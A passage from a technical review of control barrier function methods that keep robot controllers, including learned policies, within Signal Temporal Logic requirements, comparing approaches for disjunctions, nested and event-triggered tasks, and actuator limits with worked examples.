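The simulation also had no policy to correct, and its QP minimises control effort, not the distance to a proposed action. Replacing this objective with $\|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2$ doesn't change the constraint, so the invariance argument still holds as long as the policy's output is locally Lipschitz in the state. The behaviour can differ considerably, however, because a controller that minimises effort moves only when the barrier requires it, whereas a policy may push towards the edge of the allowed set for the whole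 run. The separate control law, which holds the robot still until the next removal, would also discard every action the policy proposes in the meantime.

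## Formulas the basic construction cannot take

The basic construction accepts a formula only if no temporal operator is nested inside another and the only connective is "and". Everyday requirements often break these rules. For example, "Whenever the battery is low, reach a charger within 90 seconds" has an "eventually" inside an "always". It also contains an implicit "or", because "if A then B" means "not A, or B".

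Checking whether a formula fits the basic fragment takes two steps. The first moves every "not" inwards until it applies only to predicates, which can reveal an "or", since "not both A and B" becomes "not A or not B". The second merges operators that only look nested. For example, $G_{[a,b]}G_{[c,d]}\varphi$ is the same as $G_{[a+c,\,b+d]}\varphi$, and two consecutive "eventually" operators merge in the same way. If an "or" or a nested operator remains, the formula is outside the fragment. A formula whose clock starts with an outside event, such as an alarm, is also outside it, because the designer does not know the deadline in advance.

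### When one of two alternatives disappears

Suppose the robot at $(0,0)$ may choose between two targets:

$$F_{[5,15]}\big(\|x-(10,0)\| \le 5 \;\vee\; \|x-(-10,0)\| \le 5\big).$$

"Or" corresponds to the maximum of two barriers, just as "and" corresponds to their minimum. With the allowance from the running example, the allowed set is a union of two discs of radius $10 - t/3$. The discs initially touch at the origin and then separate.

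A smooth approximation of the maximum fails immediately. At the origin, the two barriers are equal and their gradients, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, average to zero. The barrier condition then no longer depends on the input and becomes $-1/3 \ge -\alpha(0) = 0$, which is false. The QP therefore has no solution, even though the robot could drive to either side.

Wiltz and Dimarogonas, in *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions*, keep the true minimum and maximum and handle the points where they are not differentiable. Where several barriers tie, their controller solves one small QP for each. Each QP imposes the barrier condition on a single barrier and adds a constraint that keeps the state where that barrier determines the combined value. The controller then applies the solution with the lowest objective value. At the origin, one QP requires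 $u_1 \ge 1/3$ and the other $u_1 \le -1/3$. Used as a filter on the policy's proposal $(0,1)$, the method can apply either $(1/3, 1)$ or $(-1/3, 1)$, which are equally close. If the policy instead proposed $(-0.1, 1)$, slightly to the left, the filter would send the robot left.

The construction treats "or" differently depending on where it appears in the formula. When "or" is inside a temporal operator, as in "always (A or B)", the robot can move from A to B wherever the two regions overlap. When "or" joins temporal formulas, as in "always A, or always B", a branch counts only if its barrier has been non-negative since the start, so a branch is permanently ruled out once the robot abandons it.

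The true maximum does not help when an entire branch disappears. Add the condition that from second 15 to second 20 the robot must be within 8 units of $(10,0)$, with the barrier $23 - t - \|x-(10,0)\|$ until second 15. The robot must now be in this new disc as well as in one of the two target discs. On the left, the relevant discs have radii $10 - t/3$ and $23 - t$, and their centres are 20 units apart. They overlap only while

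$$\left(10 - \tfrac{t}{3}\right) + (23 - t) \ge 20, \qquad\text{that is, until } t = 9.75.$$

At that moment the last allowed point on the left is $(-3.25, 0)$, and the nearest allowed point on the right is $(3.25, 0)$. A robot that went left is stuck 6.5 units from safety, although it may have kept $b \ge 0$ until then. A slight leftward bias in the policy at time 0 may have sent it there.

Wiltz and Dimarogonas exclude such cases by assuming that every local maximum of the barrier stays above some positive constant. The left local maximum here violates this assumption because it equals $6.5 - 2t/3$, which reaches zero at 9.75 seconds. They remark that the excluded formulas need prediction. A designer can check the assumption beforehand by following each local maximum over time, which is easy for a few discs but hard for a long formula with many state variables.

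The predicate functions must again be concave, which rules out obstacle avoidance, and the system must be able to apply inputs as large as the barrier requires. In the paper's single simulation run, three robots carried out a 60-second task with several choices. For example, at least one pair had to come within 10 units of each other between seconds 10 and 20. The barrier stayed non-negative, and each control step took 16 milliseconds on average, close to the 20 available at 50 Hz.

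### Choosing the branch before the robot moves

A designer can avoid the dead end by choosing the branch in advance. A first test is whether the starting state lies in the set from which the branch is achievable. Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications*, apply this test to a task with two branches and a robot with a top speed of 1. The robot must start within 18 units of $(-4,-4)$ for the first branch and within 19 units of $(4,0)$ for the second. From $(-20,-5)$, it is about 16 units from the first point and 24.5 from the second. The first branch worked, but the QP had no solution for the second.

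Failing the test rules a branch out, but passing it does not guarantee that the robot can satisfy the branch. For a branch with several conditions, the test intersects the sets of states from which each condition is achievable separately, and the robot may be unable to achieve them all in one run.

*STL-GCS* instead searches for a complete trajectory. It represents each timed task as a set in space and time, so a shrinking disc becomes a solid funnel. These sets are convex because the predicates describe convex regions and the allowance falls linearly. The planner makes each set a node in a graph and adds edges for the orders in which the robot may pass through the sets. It combines this graph with a second one that divides the obstacle-free space into convex regions. A shortest path through the combined graph selects the branch, and a smooth curve through the selected regions gives the trajectory.

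In the example with two targets, the planner would not return the infeasible route, because no curve leads from the left funnel to the end of the task. It could still find a route that reaches the left target at second 5, which leaves the robot time to cross to the other side by second 15, even at a speed of 1. The barrier in the example excluded this route by fixing the arrival at second 15, but in STL-GCS an "eventually" task ends as soon as the robot completes it.

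The planner accepts single temporal operators and pairs of nested ones, each applied to a convex predicate, as well as "until" between two predicates. It also accepts any combination of these using "and" and "or", which it first rewrites as a list of alternatives. The list can grow quickly, since ten independent two-way choices give 1,024 alternatives. The planner does not accept "always (A or B)", because the "or" is inside the operator and cannot be moved out without changing the meaning.

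The search is a mixed-integer problem, which the method generally solves only approximately, through a convex relaxation, so the path may be longer than necessary. Any solution with a definite path still satisfies the formula. The planner needs a map of the obstacles and a simplified model of the robot as a chain of integrators. For a learned policy, the sequence of sets is more useful than the curve, because a filter can enforce the sets of the chosen branch and leave the policy free inside them. However, the planner chooses that branch by path length, so it may not be the one the policy was trained to take.

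### Recurring tasks have no single deadline

The recharging task $G_{[0,210]}F_{[0,90]}(\text{charger})$ does not fit the form $h(x) + \gamma(t)$, because there is no single time at which the allowance must reach zero. The deadline for each visit after the first depends on when the robot was last at the charger.

The formula can be unrolled into visits. If time is continuous, it holds exactly when

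- the robot reaches a charger by time 90,
- it never goes more than 90 without a visit, and
- it makes a visit at time 210 or later.

Three momentary visits are enough, for instance at 90, 180 and 270, but two are not, because the second would come at 180 at the latest.

To turn this into a formula that the basic construction accepts, the designer gives each visit its own window $[a_i, b_i]$ and replaces the nested formula with $F_{[a_1,b_1]} \wedge \dots \wedge F_{[a_n,b_n]}$. The windows must guarantee the 90-step limit even in the worst case, when the robot uses the start of one window and the end of the next:

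$$b_1 \le 90, \qquad b_{i+1} - a_i \le 90, \qquad a_n \ge 210.$$

Adding these up gives $\sum_i (b_i - a_i) \le 90n - 210$. Three visits to the charger share at most 60 steps of slack in their timing, for example in the windows $[70,90]$, $[140,160]$ and $[210,230]$. Four visits share at most 150, which allows more freedom in when to make each one.

Fixed windows exclude many schedules that the original formula allows. A filter with a timer avoids this by restarting the barrier at each visit with a deadline 90 steps later, and it stops after the first visit at or after time 210. Each restart enlarges the allowed set, so invariance still holds, as it does when the designer removes a barrier.

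The original task offers two chargers, so the formula again contains an "or". Choosing a charger for each of three visits gives $2^3 = 8$ possible plans. A nonsmooth barrier avoids listing these plans by taking the maximum over the two chargers, as long as both alternatives remain. *STL-GCS* also treats an "eventually" inside an "always" as a series of "eventually" tasks, so its graph includes the choice of charger.

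### The temporal logic tree

Other nested formulas do have a sequence of deadlines, but only once the robot has chosen a start time. For example, $F_{[0,15]}G_{[2,10]}\mu$ requires a start time within the first 15 seconds such that $\mu$ holds from 2 to 10 seconds after it. Yu and colleagues handle such formulas with a tree whose nodes alternate between operators and sets of states.

The tree of sets is built from the innermost condition outwards. The set above "eventually" contains the states from which some input brings the robot to the set below in time. The set above "always" contains the states from which some input keeps the robot in the set below for the whole interval. Suppose the innermost condition $\mu$ means "within 1 unit of $(-4,-4)$" and the robot's top speed is 1. The bottom set is then a disc of radius 1. The robot has two seconds to reach the disc once the clock starts,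 so the next set up has radius 3. It has up to 15 seconds before the clock starts, so the top set has radius 18.

The barrier derived from these sets has a disc that shrinks from radius 18 at one unit per second, reaches radius 1 at second 17 and keeps that radius until second 25. The robot can always keep up because the disc's edge never moves faster than the robot's top speed. This is an advantage over the basic construction, which assumes unlimited inputs.

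The schedule assumes the latest possible start, and the controller revises it if the robot is early. If the robot enters the disc of radius 3 at second 5, the clock starts then, and the robot must be in the small disc from second 7 to second 15. The designer doesn't have to compute a new barrier, because the controller shifts the old one ten seconds earlier. The allowed disc then shrinks instantly from radius 13 to radius 3, which is safe only because the robot is already inside the smaller disc. This rule is awkward for a filter because a policy that only passes through the disc at second 5 still starts the task, and the robot can't come back to do it later.

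The tree is not equivalent to the formula for recurring tasks, although the paper claims it is once the designer has removed "until" and moved every "or" to the top. In the tree, operators below an "always" inherit its interval unchanged, and an "eventually" among them can only shift the whole interval. For the recharging task, the tree therefore requires the robot to stay at the charger for 210 uninterrupted steps, starting within the first 90. A robot that does this satisfies the formula, so the method remains sound in this case. But the tree excludes a robot that visits the charger at steps 90, 180 and 270, which is the behavior the formula was meant to specify.

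One of the paper's examples includes $G_{[0,1]}F_{[2,3]}\mu_1$. A momentary visit at second 3 satisfies this formula, but the tree requires a stay of one second. The difference is hard to notice with intervals this short. Designers should unroll an "eventually" inside an "always" before building the tree.

Removing "until" and "or" also makes the requirements stricter. The paper replaces $\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]}\varphi_2$ with $G_{[0,b]}\varphi_1 \wedge F_{[a,b]}\varphi_2$, so the robot must maintain the first condition up to time $b$ even if it has already achieved the second. "Always (A or B)" becomes "always A, or always B", which rules out the switch from A to B that the nonsmooth barrier permits.

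The main work is computing the reachable sets, which software can do for linear systems with several thousand state variables. The problem is undecidable in general for nonlinear systems, and Yu and colleagues use a numerical method for their wheeled robot, which has three state variables. Their final theorem assumes that the online optimisation always has a solution, but two individually valid barriers can conflict when they overlap in time. The suggested remedies, such as planning with a smaller input range than the real one, are empirical.

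In the paper's tests, every trajectory satisfied its formula within the input limits, both for a robot with direct velocity control and for the wheeled robot. The first robot's nominal controller steered towards the barrier with the earliest deadline, and the wheeled robot's nominal controller was similar. A learned policy may push in the opposite direction, and these tests provide little evidence about that case.

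### Requirements triggered by events

The requirement "if the alarm sounds, be at the target within 10 seconds" has a deadline that depends on when the alarm sounds, so the designer cannot unroll it in advance. The filter can instead add a barrier when the alarm sounds, with a deadline 10 seconds later. This works only if the robot is already close enough to the target at that moment. With a top speed of 1 unit per second and a target region of radius 5 units, the robot must be within 15 units of the target's centre whenever an alarm is possible. The requirement therefore imposes a permanent "always" condition, which the policy must satisfy even if no alarm ever sounds. With two alarms and two distant targets, there may be no position close enough to both.

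Gundana and Kress-Gazit introduced event-based STL in 2021 for tasks of this kind. It extends STL with events that the robot does not control. Their method combines barriers with an automaton, a finite set of modes with rules for moving between them. The mode records which obligations are outstanding and determines which barriers are active, and it changes when an event occurs or a task is completed. The robot satisfies the specification when that is possible, and the user receives feedback when it is not. This guarantee is weaker than invariance, but no method can guarantee a response to an event that occurs when the robot is too far away.

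Some formulas look reactive but don't depend on the outside world. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* includes an example in which a quadrotor must go on to a second target 6 to 7 seconds after it reaches the first, then to a third, and so on for 42 seconds. The triggers are the quadrotor's own positions, so a designer can plan the whole run in advance.

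### Tubes for arbitrary formulas

That paper's answer to complicated formulas is a spatiotemporal tube, a ball whose centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$ change over time. If every path inside the tube satisfies the formula, the barrier

$$b(x,t) = 1 - \frac{\|x - c(t)\|^2}{r(t)^2}$$

enforces it, whatever operators the formula contains. All the logic goes into finding the tube.

The designer chooses a family of functions for the centre and the radius, and a program searches for the coefficients. It evaluates the formula's robustness at a finite number of sample points. The worst shortfall it finds is $\eta$, which is negative if there is a margin at every sample. Let $\epsilon$ be the greatest distance from any point to the nearest sample, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant that bounds how fast the checked quantities can change between samples. If $\eta + L\epsilon < 0$, the margin at the samples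 is large enough to guarantee that the checked conditions also hold between them.

In the reported comparisons, the search took 0.50 and 0.43 seconds on two benchmark tasks with an "always" inside an "eventually", while a mixed-integer method took 46 and 85 seconds. However, the paper doesn't report the sampling distance or Lipschitz constants for its case studies, so readers cannot confirm that the condition held. Each additional state variable also multiplies the number of samples. With a grid spacing of 0.1, the paper's parametrisation needs about 20 million points for a 50-second task in the plane and over a billion for the same task in three dimensions.

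The certificate also has a gap. The lemma behind it covers only paths that keep a fixed relative position in the tube, such as "always halfway between the centre and the left edge", but a real path can change its relative position. Suppose the robot must visit a disc of radius 0.5 at some time, and a tube of radius 1 starts centred on the disc and then circles it once, with its centre 0.75 units from the disc's centre. Every path with a fixed relative position crosses the disc with a robustness of at least 0.125, so the check passes. But a robot that always stays on the outer side of the tube never touches the disc and therefore violates the formula.

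A designer can fix this for a simple "eventually" by requiring the whole ball to be inside the target at one common time. Without this requirement, the certificate does not cover everything a filter needs, because a learned policy can steer the system anywhere the barrier permits.

The "full class" in the title refers to the formulas the method can be applied to, not the ways of satisfying them. Each tube follows one route, so with two alternative targets it leads to only one of them, and the search may find no tube even though the task is possible. The paper's argument that the barrier is valid also relies only on the ball never being empty. This is not enough, because a differential-drive robot, for instance, cannot follow a tube that moves sideways. The paper leaves input limits to future work.

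### A barrier around one successful run

Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, start from a single demonstration $s(t)$ that satisfies the formula. If the robustness changes by at most $L$ for each unit that a path moves away from the demonstration, every path within a distance of $\rho(s)/L$ satisfies the formula too. The barrier is therefore

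$$b(x,t) = \rho(s)^2 - L^2\|x - s(t)\|^2.$$

Unlike the certificate for tubes, this argument covers wandering paths, because the bound applies to any path that stays close at every moment.

In the running example, $L = 1$ because $h$ is based on a distance. If the demonstration is the earlier path that drives along the axis at half a unit per second and turns around after 12 seconds, its robustness is 1. The robot must then stay within one unit of that path, even during the pointless return. Following the policy's proposal $(0,1)$ would take the robot out of this tube in about 0.9 seconds. A demonstration that drives to the centre of the target at speed 1 and stops there has a robustness of 5, so the tube's radius is also 5. The radius is constant, so one narrow passage in the task narrows the tube everywhere.

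The paper proves that every STL formula has a robustness measure with such a bound, but the measure used in the proof does not suffice for the method. For each predicate, it takes the negative of the distance to the region where the predicate holds. This is zero everywhere inside the region, so a successful demonstration would have zero robustness and a tube of radius zero. A signed distance, which is positive inside the region, fixes this and has $L = 1$.

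The theorem for the barrier again assumes full actuation and unlimited inputs. Neither assumption holds for the paper's test robot, which has three state variables but only two inputs, and whose controller clips the input to the robot's limits after filtering. In 145 simulated runs and 15 on the Robotarium, a multi-robot testbed at Georgia Tech, the barrier still stayed positive and the robot hit nothing. Two of the hardware runs timed out before the robot reached its goal.

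These runs are evidence for combining frequent replanning with a filter, but only indirect evidence for the theorem. The controller requested a new demonstration every 0.25 seconds and reset the clock each time, so it never reached the 10-second deadline for making progress. The moving obstacles stopped whenever they came within 0.2 metres of the robot. The task did include an outside event, a signal to head for a home cell instead of a goal, and the robot responded by replanning.

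The method mainly requires a demonstration, and finding one can be as hard as solving the task. A policy that sometimes succeeds in simulation could supply its own, which would also keep the tube close to the policy's usual behaviour.

### Comparing the methods

| Formula type | Method | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or", if no alternative disappears | Nonsmooth barriers (Wiltz and Dimarogonas) | State stays in the allowed set | Concave predicates, unlimited inputs, several QPs at ties |
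| "Or" between timed tasks, including alternatives that can disappear | Planning the branch first (*STL-GCS*) | Any plan found satisfies the formula | Map, planning model, convex predicates, a graph search |
| "Eventually" inside "always" | Unrolling into timed visits | The visits imply the formula | Fixed windows exclude valid schedules; a timer avoids this |
| "Always" inside "eventually", and deeper nesting | Temporal logic tree (Yu and colleagues) | Formula holds if the online optimisation stays solvable | Reachable sets; stricter versions of "until" and "always (A or B)" |
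| Deadlines triggered by outside events | Event-based STL with an automaton | Satisfaction when possible | Robot must stay close enough to respond |
| Any formula for which the search finds a tube | Spatiotemporal tubes | Covers paths with a fixed relative position; others need an extra check | Dense sampling, Lipschitz constants, one route, no input limits |
| Any formula with a known successful run | Barrier around a demonstration (Akella and colleagues) | Every path close enough to the run satisfies the formula | The run itself, a Lipschitz constant, full actuation, unlimited inputs |

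## Keeping the filter solvable when actuators are limited

Many of the guarantees so far assume that the system can apply whatever input the barrier requires. Real actuators have limits, so the filter's optimisation needs a second constraint:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition and} \quad \|u\| \le u_{\max}.$$

Clipping the filter's output afterwards can violate constraints that the filter could satisfy with the limit inside the optimisation. Suppose the robot in the running example has a top speed of 0.5. At time 0, the filter outputs $(1/3, 1)$ without the limit, which has length 1.05. Scaling this down to 0.5 gives about $(0.16, 0.47)$, so the robot approaches the target at less than half the required speed of $1/3$. With the limit inside the optimisation, the result is about $(0.33, 0.37)$, which satisfies both constraints.

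A limit on the length of $u$ confines it to a circle, which is a nonlinear constraint, so the problem is no longer strictly a QP. Replacing the circle with an inscribed octagon makes the constraints linear again. However, the octagon guarantees a speed of only 0.46 in every direction, so the designer must use that lower figure when building the barrier.

### Four separate questions

Once the limit is part of the problem, it can contradict the barrier condition. The word "feasible" can then refer to four different things:

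- Does any trajectory satisfy the formula, given the starting state, the dynamics and the input limits?
- Is the barrier valid, meaning that every state in its allowed set has an admissible input that meets the barrier condition?
- If there are several barriers, does one admissible input meet all their conditions at once?
- Does the QP have a solution at the current step?

The solver answers only the last question. If the barriers are valid and compatible throughout the allowed set, the QP always has a solution. The reverse does not hold, because a solution now is no promise of one later. (That stronger property is recursive feasibility, a central concern for predictive filters.)

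In the running example, a robot with a top speed of 0.25 covers at most 3.75 units in 15 seconds, but it starts 5 units from the edge of the target region. No trajectory can therefore satisfy the formula, regardless of the barrier chosen. The linear barrier $10 - t/3 - \|x-(10,0)\|$ requires $u_1 \ge 1/3$ at the start, so the QP correctly fails at its first step.

At a top speed of 0.5, the task is possible and the linear barrier is valid, because its edge moves at only $1/3$. But it is stricter than it needs to be. A robot at distance $d$ from the target's centre can still arrive on time exactly when $d \le 5 + 0.5(15 - t)$. The largest workable barrier is therefore

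$$b(x,t) = 12.5 - \frac{t}{2} - \|x-(10,0)\|.$$

The set's edge moves at exactly the robot's top speed, so a robot on the edge can stay in the set only by moving at full speed. From any state outside the set, the robot can no longer satisfy the requirement.

The robot starts with $b = 2.5$, and $b$ falls by 0.5 per second while it stands still, so it can wait 5 seconds before it has to head for the target. The policy commands it to drive straight up, which at top speed shortens that time to 4.5 seconds. Driving directly away from the target would shorten it to 2.5 seconds. These are the latest possible times, and the filter intervenes earlier if $\alpha$ is gentle. With $\alpha(r) = r/2$, the filter starts moving a waiting robot after 3 seconds.

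The barrier $20 - t - \|x-(10,0)\|$ also encodes the task correctly, but its edge moves at 1 unit per second, twice the robot's top speed, so it is not valid. With $\alpha(r) = r/2$ and the policy driving straight up at 0.5, the filter does not intervene until about second 7.1. The QP still has a solution at every step until about second 8.8, but the robot lost its last chance of meeting the deadline at second 4.5, so the solver detects the problem more than four seconds too late.

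### Time remaining minus travel time

Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, build the top speed into the barrier from the start. They assume the same kind of robot as in the running example, whose velocity is its input. For each task $i$, their barrier is

$$b_i(x,t) = r_i(t) + \frac{\rho_i(x)}{u_{\max}},$$

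where $r_i$ is the time remaining and $\rho_i$ is the signed distance to the target region, negative outside it. The barrier is the time remaining minus the travel time, measured in seconds.

For the running example, it equals $(15 - t) - (d - 5)/0.5 = 25 - t - 2d$, which is twice the largest workable barrier. It starts at 5, which is the robot's spare time. While the robot has spare time, it may stand still or move away from its target.

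Several such barriers can conflict even though each is valid. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a line starts at $x = 8$. It must be between 10 and 11 at some time in the first 5 seconds, and between 4 and 5 at some time from second 1 to second 6. Suppose its top speed is 1.5. Both barriers are positive at the start, with 3.7 and 4 seconds to spare. But if the robot is still near 8.25 at second 3.83, it has no spare time left for either target, and the two barriers require full speed in opposite directions.

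The remedy is to choose an order for the tasks and make the robot complete each one early enough for the rest. For a sequence of target regions $P_1, P_2, \dots, P_k$, the sequential barriers are

$$b_i^{\text{seq}}(x,t) = r_i(t) - \frac{\text{dist}(x,P_1) + D(P_1,P_2) + \dots + D(P_{i-1},P_i)}{u_{\max}}, \qquad i = 2, \dots, k.$$

$D(P,Q)$ is the distance to region $Q$ from the point of region $P$ that is farthest from $Q$. The filter enforces the smallest sequential barrier together with the ordinary barrier for the first task in the sequence. When the robot completes a task, the method deletes that task from the sequence.

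In the example, going right first gives $b_2^{\text{seq}} = 2 - t - (10 - x)/1.5$, which is about 0.67 at the start, so the robot can wait about two thirds of a second before it has to leave for the right-hand target. Going left first would require a worst-case journey of 9 units in 5 seconds, which is faster than the robot can move.

The method is conservative because it uses the worst-case distance. It assumes that the robot enters the right-hand region at 10 but leaves from 11, so the robot would have to travel 8 units in 6 seconds, at a speed of 1.33. The actual journey is 7 units, which requires a speed of only 1.17. If the robot's top speed is between these two values, the method finds no valid order for a task that the robot could complete.

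The method checks every possible task order and picks the one with the most total spare time. Five tasks have 120 orders, and each "or" in the requirement adds alternatives. The robot does not have to follow the chosen order. If it completes a later task first, the shortened sequence still fits the deadlines because of the triangle inequality.

The remaining time depends on the operator:

| Formula | Remaining time at the start | Afterwards |
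|---|---|---|
| $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | $b$ | Remove the barrier after a visit within the interval |
| $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | $a$ | Hold the remaining time at one control step $\Delta t$ until $b$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}G_{[c,d]}\varphi$ | $b + c$ | Hold it at $\Delta t$ for a duration of $d - c$ |
| $G_{[a,b]}F_{[c,d]}\varphi$ | $a + d$ | Reset it to $d$ after each visit and find a new order |

Holding the remaining time at $\Delta t$, taken literally, lets the robot stray up to $u_{\max}\Delta t$ outside the region during an "always" task. Shrinking the region by that distance prevents this.

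The treatment of recurring tasks has a larger gap. The theorem requires checking the order only once, at the start, and its proof assumes that a new order exists after every visit. Suppose a robot starts at station A and must visit it at least every 10 seconds for the first 20 seconds. It must also visit B, 8 seconds away, by second 15. The order "A, then B" passes the check because reaching A takes no time and reaching B takes 8 of the 15 seconds available. But the round trip takes 16 seconds, so the robot cannot be back at A in time. A designer can catch this conflict by unrolling the recurring task into separate visits and checking the whole list before the robot starts.

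In simulation, the method handled a five-part task with a recurring visit, two further visits, a ten-second stay and a final choice between two regions. Solving it took 0.48 seconds in total, compared with 2.29 seconds for a trajectory optimiser that uses smoothed robustness and 9.24 seconds for a mixed-integer method. The control cost was 39 per cent higher than the trajectory optimiser's and 19 per cent higher than the mixed-integer method's, because the method decides one step at a time.

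Yüksel and colleagues, who use sequential barriers during reinforcement learning, build on an earlier version for targets that move unpredictably at a bounded speed. That earlier version adds a margin equal to the farthest distance the target could travel in the remaining time. If the target in the running example can move at 0.1 units per second, it could retreat 1.5 units before the deadline, which cuts the robot's spare time at the start from 5 seconds to 2.

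All this assumes that travel time equals distance divided by speed, which isn't true for a car that has to turn first or a heavy vehicle that has to speed up.

### Systems with inertia

When the input is an acceleration, the filter needs a high-order barrier. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, give the version for moving sets:

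$$\psi_0 = b(x,t), \qquad \psi_i = \dot\psi_{i-1} + \alpha_i(\psi_{i-1}), \quad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Here $m$ is the relative degree, and the filter imposes $\psi_m \ge 0$. The guarantee requires all of $\psi_0, \dots, \psi_{m-1}$ to be non-negative at the start.

Consider a cart that drives towards a wall at speed $v$, with a distance $h$ left. Its input $u$ is its acceleration towards the wall, and its brakes can supply at most 2 m/s². With $\alpha_1(r) = k_1 r$ and $\alpha_2(r) = k_2 r$, the recursion gives

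$$\psi_1 = k_1 h - v, \qquad \psi_2 = -u - k_1 v + k_2\psi_1.$$

The condition $\psi_1 \ge 0$ requires $v \le k_1 h$, a speed limit that falls as the distance $h$ shrinks. When the cart is at this limit, $\psi_2 \ge 0$ requires it to brake at a rate of at least $k_1 v$.

With $k_1 = 1$, the filter allows the cart to drive at 10 m/s when it is 10 metres from the wall. It then requires braking at 10 m/s², five times the most the brakes can deliver. The cart needs 25 metres to stop from that speed, so the set includes states from which it will hit the wall.

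Capping the speed as well can make the barrier valid. If the cart never exceeds 5 m/s and $k_1 = 2/5 = 0.4$, the required braking $k_1 v$ never exceeds 2 m/s². At top speed the cart must stay 12.5 metres from the wall, twice its stopping distance of 6.25 metres. At 1 m/s it must stay 2.5 metres away, although it can stop in 0.25 metres.

A better choice of $\alpha_1$ removes most of this waste. The cart can stop in time exactly when $v \le \sqrt{2 \cdot 2 \cdot h}$, so replacing $k_1 h$ with this square root gives the largest workable set. However, the root has infinite slope at $h = 0$, which violates the smoothness assumption. Using $\sqrt{4(h+c)} - \sqrt{4c}$ with a small $c > 0$ avoids this and makes the set only slightly smaller.

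Inertia also affects deadlines. Suppose the robot in the running example starts at rest and controls its acceleration. For the linear barrier, $b = 0$ and $\dot b = -1/3$ at the start, so $\psi_1 = -1/3$ for any $k_1$. The robot cannot reach a speed of $1/3$ instantly, so the guarantee does not apply. The barrier $12.5 - t/2 - \|x-(10,0)\|$ starts at 2.5, which gives $\psi_1 = 2.5k_1 - 0.5$, and this is non-negative for $k_1 \ge 0.2$.

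At $k_1 = 0.2$, the robot must immediately accelerate towards the target at 0.1 units per second squared. At $k_1 = 1$, it may be able to wait almost 4 seconds, but must then accelerate at up to 0.5 units per second squared. A designer who knows the actuator limit can choose $k_1$ accordingly.

### Three ways to obtain a valid barrier

Most systems lack the cart's simple formula for stopping distance, and three recent papers offer substitutes. In *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulate a backup controller online and allow a state if that controller would still reach the target on time. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Input Constraints*, Jagabathula and Jagtap (2026) train one neural network as the barrier and another as the controller. Liu and colleagues keep barriers of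 the form $h(x) + \gamma(t)$ and train networks to set their parameters. Their method builds on BarrierNet, a neural network layer that solves the filter's QP and passes gradients back through it.

| | Backup barriers | Neural barrier | BarrierNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | "Always" and "eventually", joined by "and" | The same, plus "or" inside an operator | "Always" and "eventually", joined by "and" |
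| System | Known, control-affine | Known; the input may enter nonlinearly | Known, control-affine |
| Input limits | In the backup controller, but not in the printed QP | Built into the controller network's output | In the QP in theory; part of the training objective in the tests |
| Stated guarantee | Arrival by the deadline if an input meets the constraints throughout | Satisfaction from every state in the learned set if a validity condition holds | Satisfaction for as long as the QP has a solution |
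| Simulations | One 6-second run with a double integrator | Four systems, a few starting states each | Double integrator and unicycle, 4 to 10 plotted runs per task |

**Backup barriers.** Let $\pi$ be the backup controller and $\Phi(x,t)$ the state it would reach by the deadline, starting from $x$ at time $t$. The barrier is $h(\Phi(x,t))$. In the running example, a natural backup is to drive straight at the target at top speed. From distance $d$ this ends at distance $d - 0.5(15-t)$, so the barrier is

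$$5 - \big(d - 0.5(15 - t)\big) = 12.5 - \frac{t}{2} - d,$$

the largest workable barrier again. A worse backup gives a smaller set. If it drives at only 0.4, the barrier is $11 - 0.4t - d$, and the robot can wait 2.5 seconds instead of 5.

Earlier backup barriers used a fixed horizon, which guarantees only that the robot could reach the target within, say, 10 seconds from now. A robot can satisfy that condition forever without going anywhere. Zhang and colleagues shorten the horizon as the deadline approaches, which adds a term to the constraint:

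$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}^{\top}\left(\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}\,\dot x - f_\pi(\Phi)\right) \ge -\alpha(h(\Phi)).$$

Here $f_\pi(\Phi)$ is the velocity that the system would have at the predicted endpoint under the backup controller.

With a fixed backup controller $\pi$, the QP always has a solution because $u = \pi(x)$ satisfies the constraint. Applying this input keeps the robot on the predicted path, so the endpoint stays where it is and the left side of the constraint is zero. The input also respects the actuator limits if the backup controller does.

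This argument is weaker for the paper's own version. Its backup is a model predictive controller that plans a new path at every step, so the endpoint can move. It also uses a separate backup for each "eventually" task, and two backups may require different inputs. The simulation does not test this conflict, because the constraints for its two targets are active one after the other. The robot avoided an obstacle and reached the targets at 2.77 and 5.76 seconds, before their deadlines of 3 and 6 seconds. The paper gives no numerical acceleration limit for this run, so the result is not evidence about how the filter performs under tight actuator limits.

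The horizon length also matters. The simulation used 2 seconds, so the target must be reachable within 2 seconds when its constraint becomes active. The running example would need a horizon of at least 10 seconds, and a longer horizon increases the computation needed for online planning. The paper already rates its method as needing more computation than the two earlier methods it compares it with.

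To train a neural barrier, Jagabathula and Jagtap start from the states that satisfy the formula's active conditions at each time. During training, they repeatedly discard sample states where the learned barrier is negative or too steep, aiming to keep only the states from which the limited inputs suffice. The last layer of the controller network clips its output to the actuator limits. If training succeeds, the controller provides an admissible input at every allowed state. For a control-affine system, a designer could then discard the controller and use the barrier to filter another policy.

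Training checks only a finite number of samples, and a validity condition is supposed to cover the states in between. As with the tubes in the previous section, the condition is $\eta + L\epsilon \le 0$, where every state and time lies within $\epsilon$ of a sample, $-\eta$ is the margin by which the conditions hold at the samples, and $L$ bounds how fast the checked quantities change.

As printed, these requirements contradict each other. In the paper's example of a robot with Mecanum wheels, $\eta = -0.0664$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, so $L$ can be at most 3.32. The barrier must be at least 0.0664 at every sample inside the allowed set and below $-0.0664$ at every sample outside it. At least one inside sample lies within $2\epsilon = 0.04$ of an outside sample, so the barrier's slope between them must exceed $0.133/0.04 = 3.32$. But $L$ is at least $\alpha = 2.5$ times the barrier's steepest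 slope, so it must exceed 8.3, which is above the limit of 3.32.

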